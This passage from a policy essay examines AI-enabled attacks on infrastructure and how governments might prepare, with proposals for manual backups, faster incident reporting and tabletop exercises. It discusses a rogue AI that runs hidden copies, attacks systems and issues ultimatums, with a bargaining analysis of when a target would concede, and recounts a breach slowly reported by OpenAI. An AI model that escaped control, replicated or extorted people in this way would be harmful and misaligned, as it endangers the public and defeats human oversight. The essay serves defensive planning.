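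The result is sensitive to the numbers. With these values, the target would concede to the hidden copies once *a* fell below about 0.61, so the AI would not need to be very trustworthy. It might be trustworthy enough if all its copies kept the same goals and could coordinate, in which case Salib and Goldstein think it makes sense to treat them as a single decision-maker. If some copies had changed or lost contact, no one could negotiate on their behalf. In the last row, even a believable promise isn't enough, because the AI asks for something the target values too highly.

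### What governments can do beforehand

Some preparations help whether the attacker is a state, a gang or an AI. The crews in Braham and Ukraine restored service quickly because they could run their equipment by hand, which lowers *H*. Crews lose this skill without practice, so utilities need to rehearse with the control system switched off. Players in the RAND exercise asked for manual backups and a way to shut down particular systems without shutting down everything. The government could not provide these alone, because private companies make and operate most of the equipment.

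About 80% of American waterworks lack even basic cybersecurity, according to *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), a commentary by Franklin Kramer and two co-authors. It adds that the EPA has no clear authority to impose broad requirements. Two senators have proposed tiered standards and $600 million a year to help pay for them. If that money bought tolerable protection, Libicki's ceiling on what an attacker could demand would be fairly low.

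Fast recovery depends on having backups and testing them. The NSA lost a network during maintenance, with no attacker involved, when systems failed to restart. A utility that rushes to repair a weakness after a demonstration could cause a longer outage than the hackers did.

Governments also need to learn quickly when an AI has attacked something. In the Australian case, OpenAI held the best evidence, but its security team took almost two months to record the breach and another month to report it by email. The email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI sent it. If the email had carried an ultimatum with a 48-hour deadline, the deadline would have passed a week before the prime minister's office heard. AI companies could agree to report such incidents within days to a named official who is always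 on call, and to give investigators the records they need to tell an accident from an attack.

The same plan could settle who may reply to a demand, what proof of authorship they should require, and how they would check a promise to stop. RAND's players wanted a private channel to China on rogue AI, set up in advance so that both governments would know the threat and could coordinate a response. They also wanted communications that an AI could not compromise, and rules of engagement for this kind of threat. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which senior officials played cabinet members facing an AI-enabled crisis. A useful next exercise would give the players a two-hour outage, an anonymous demand and a deadline, and see whether any of them wanted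 to meet the demand.
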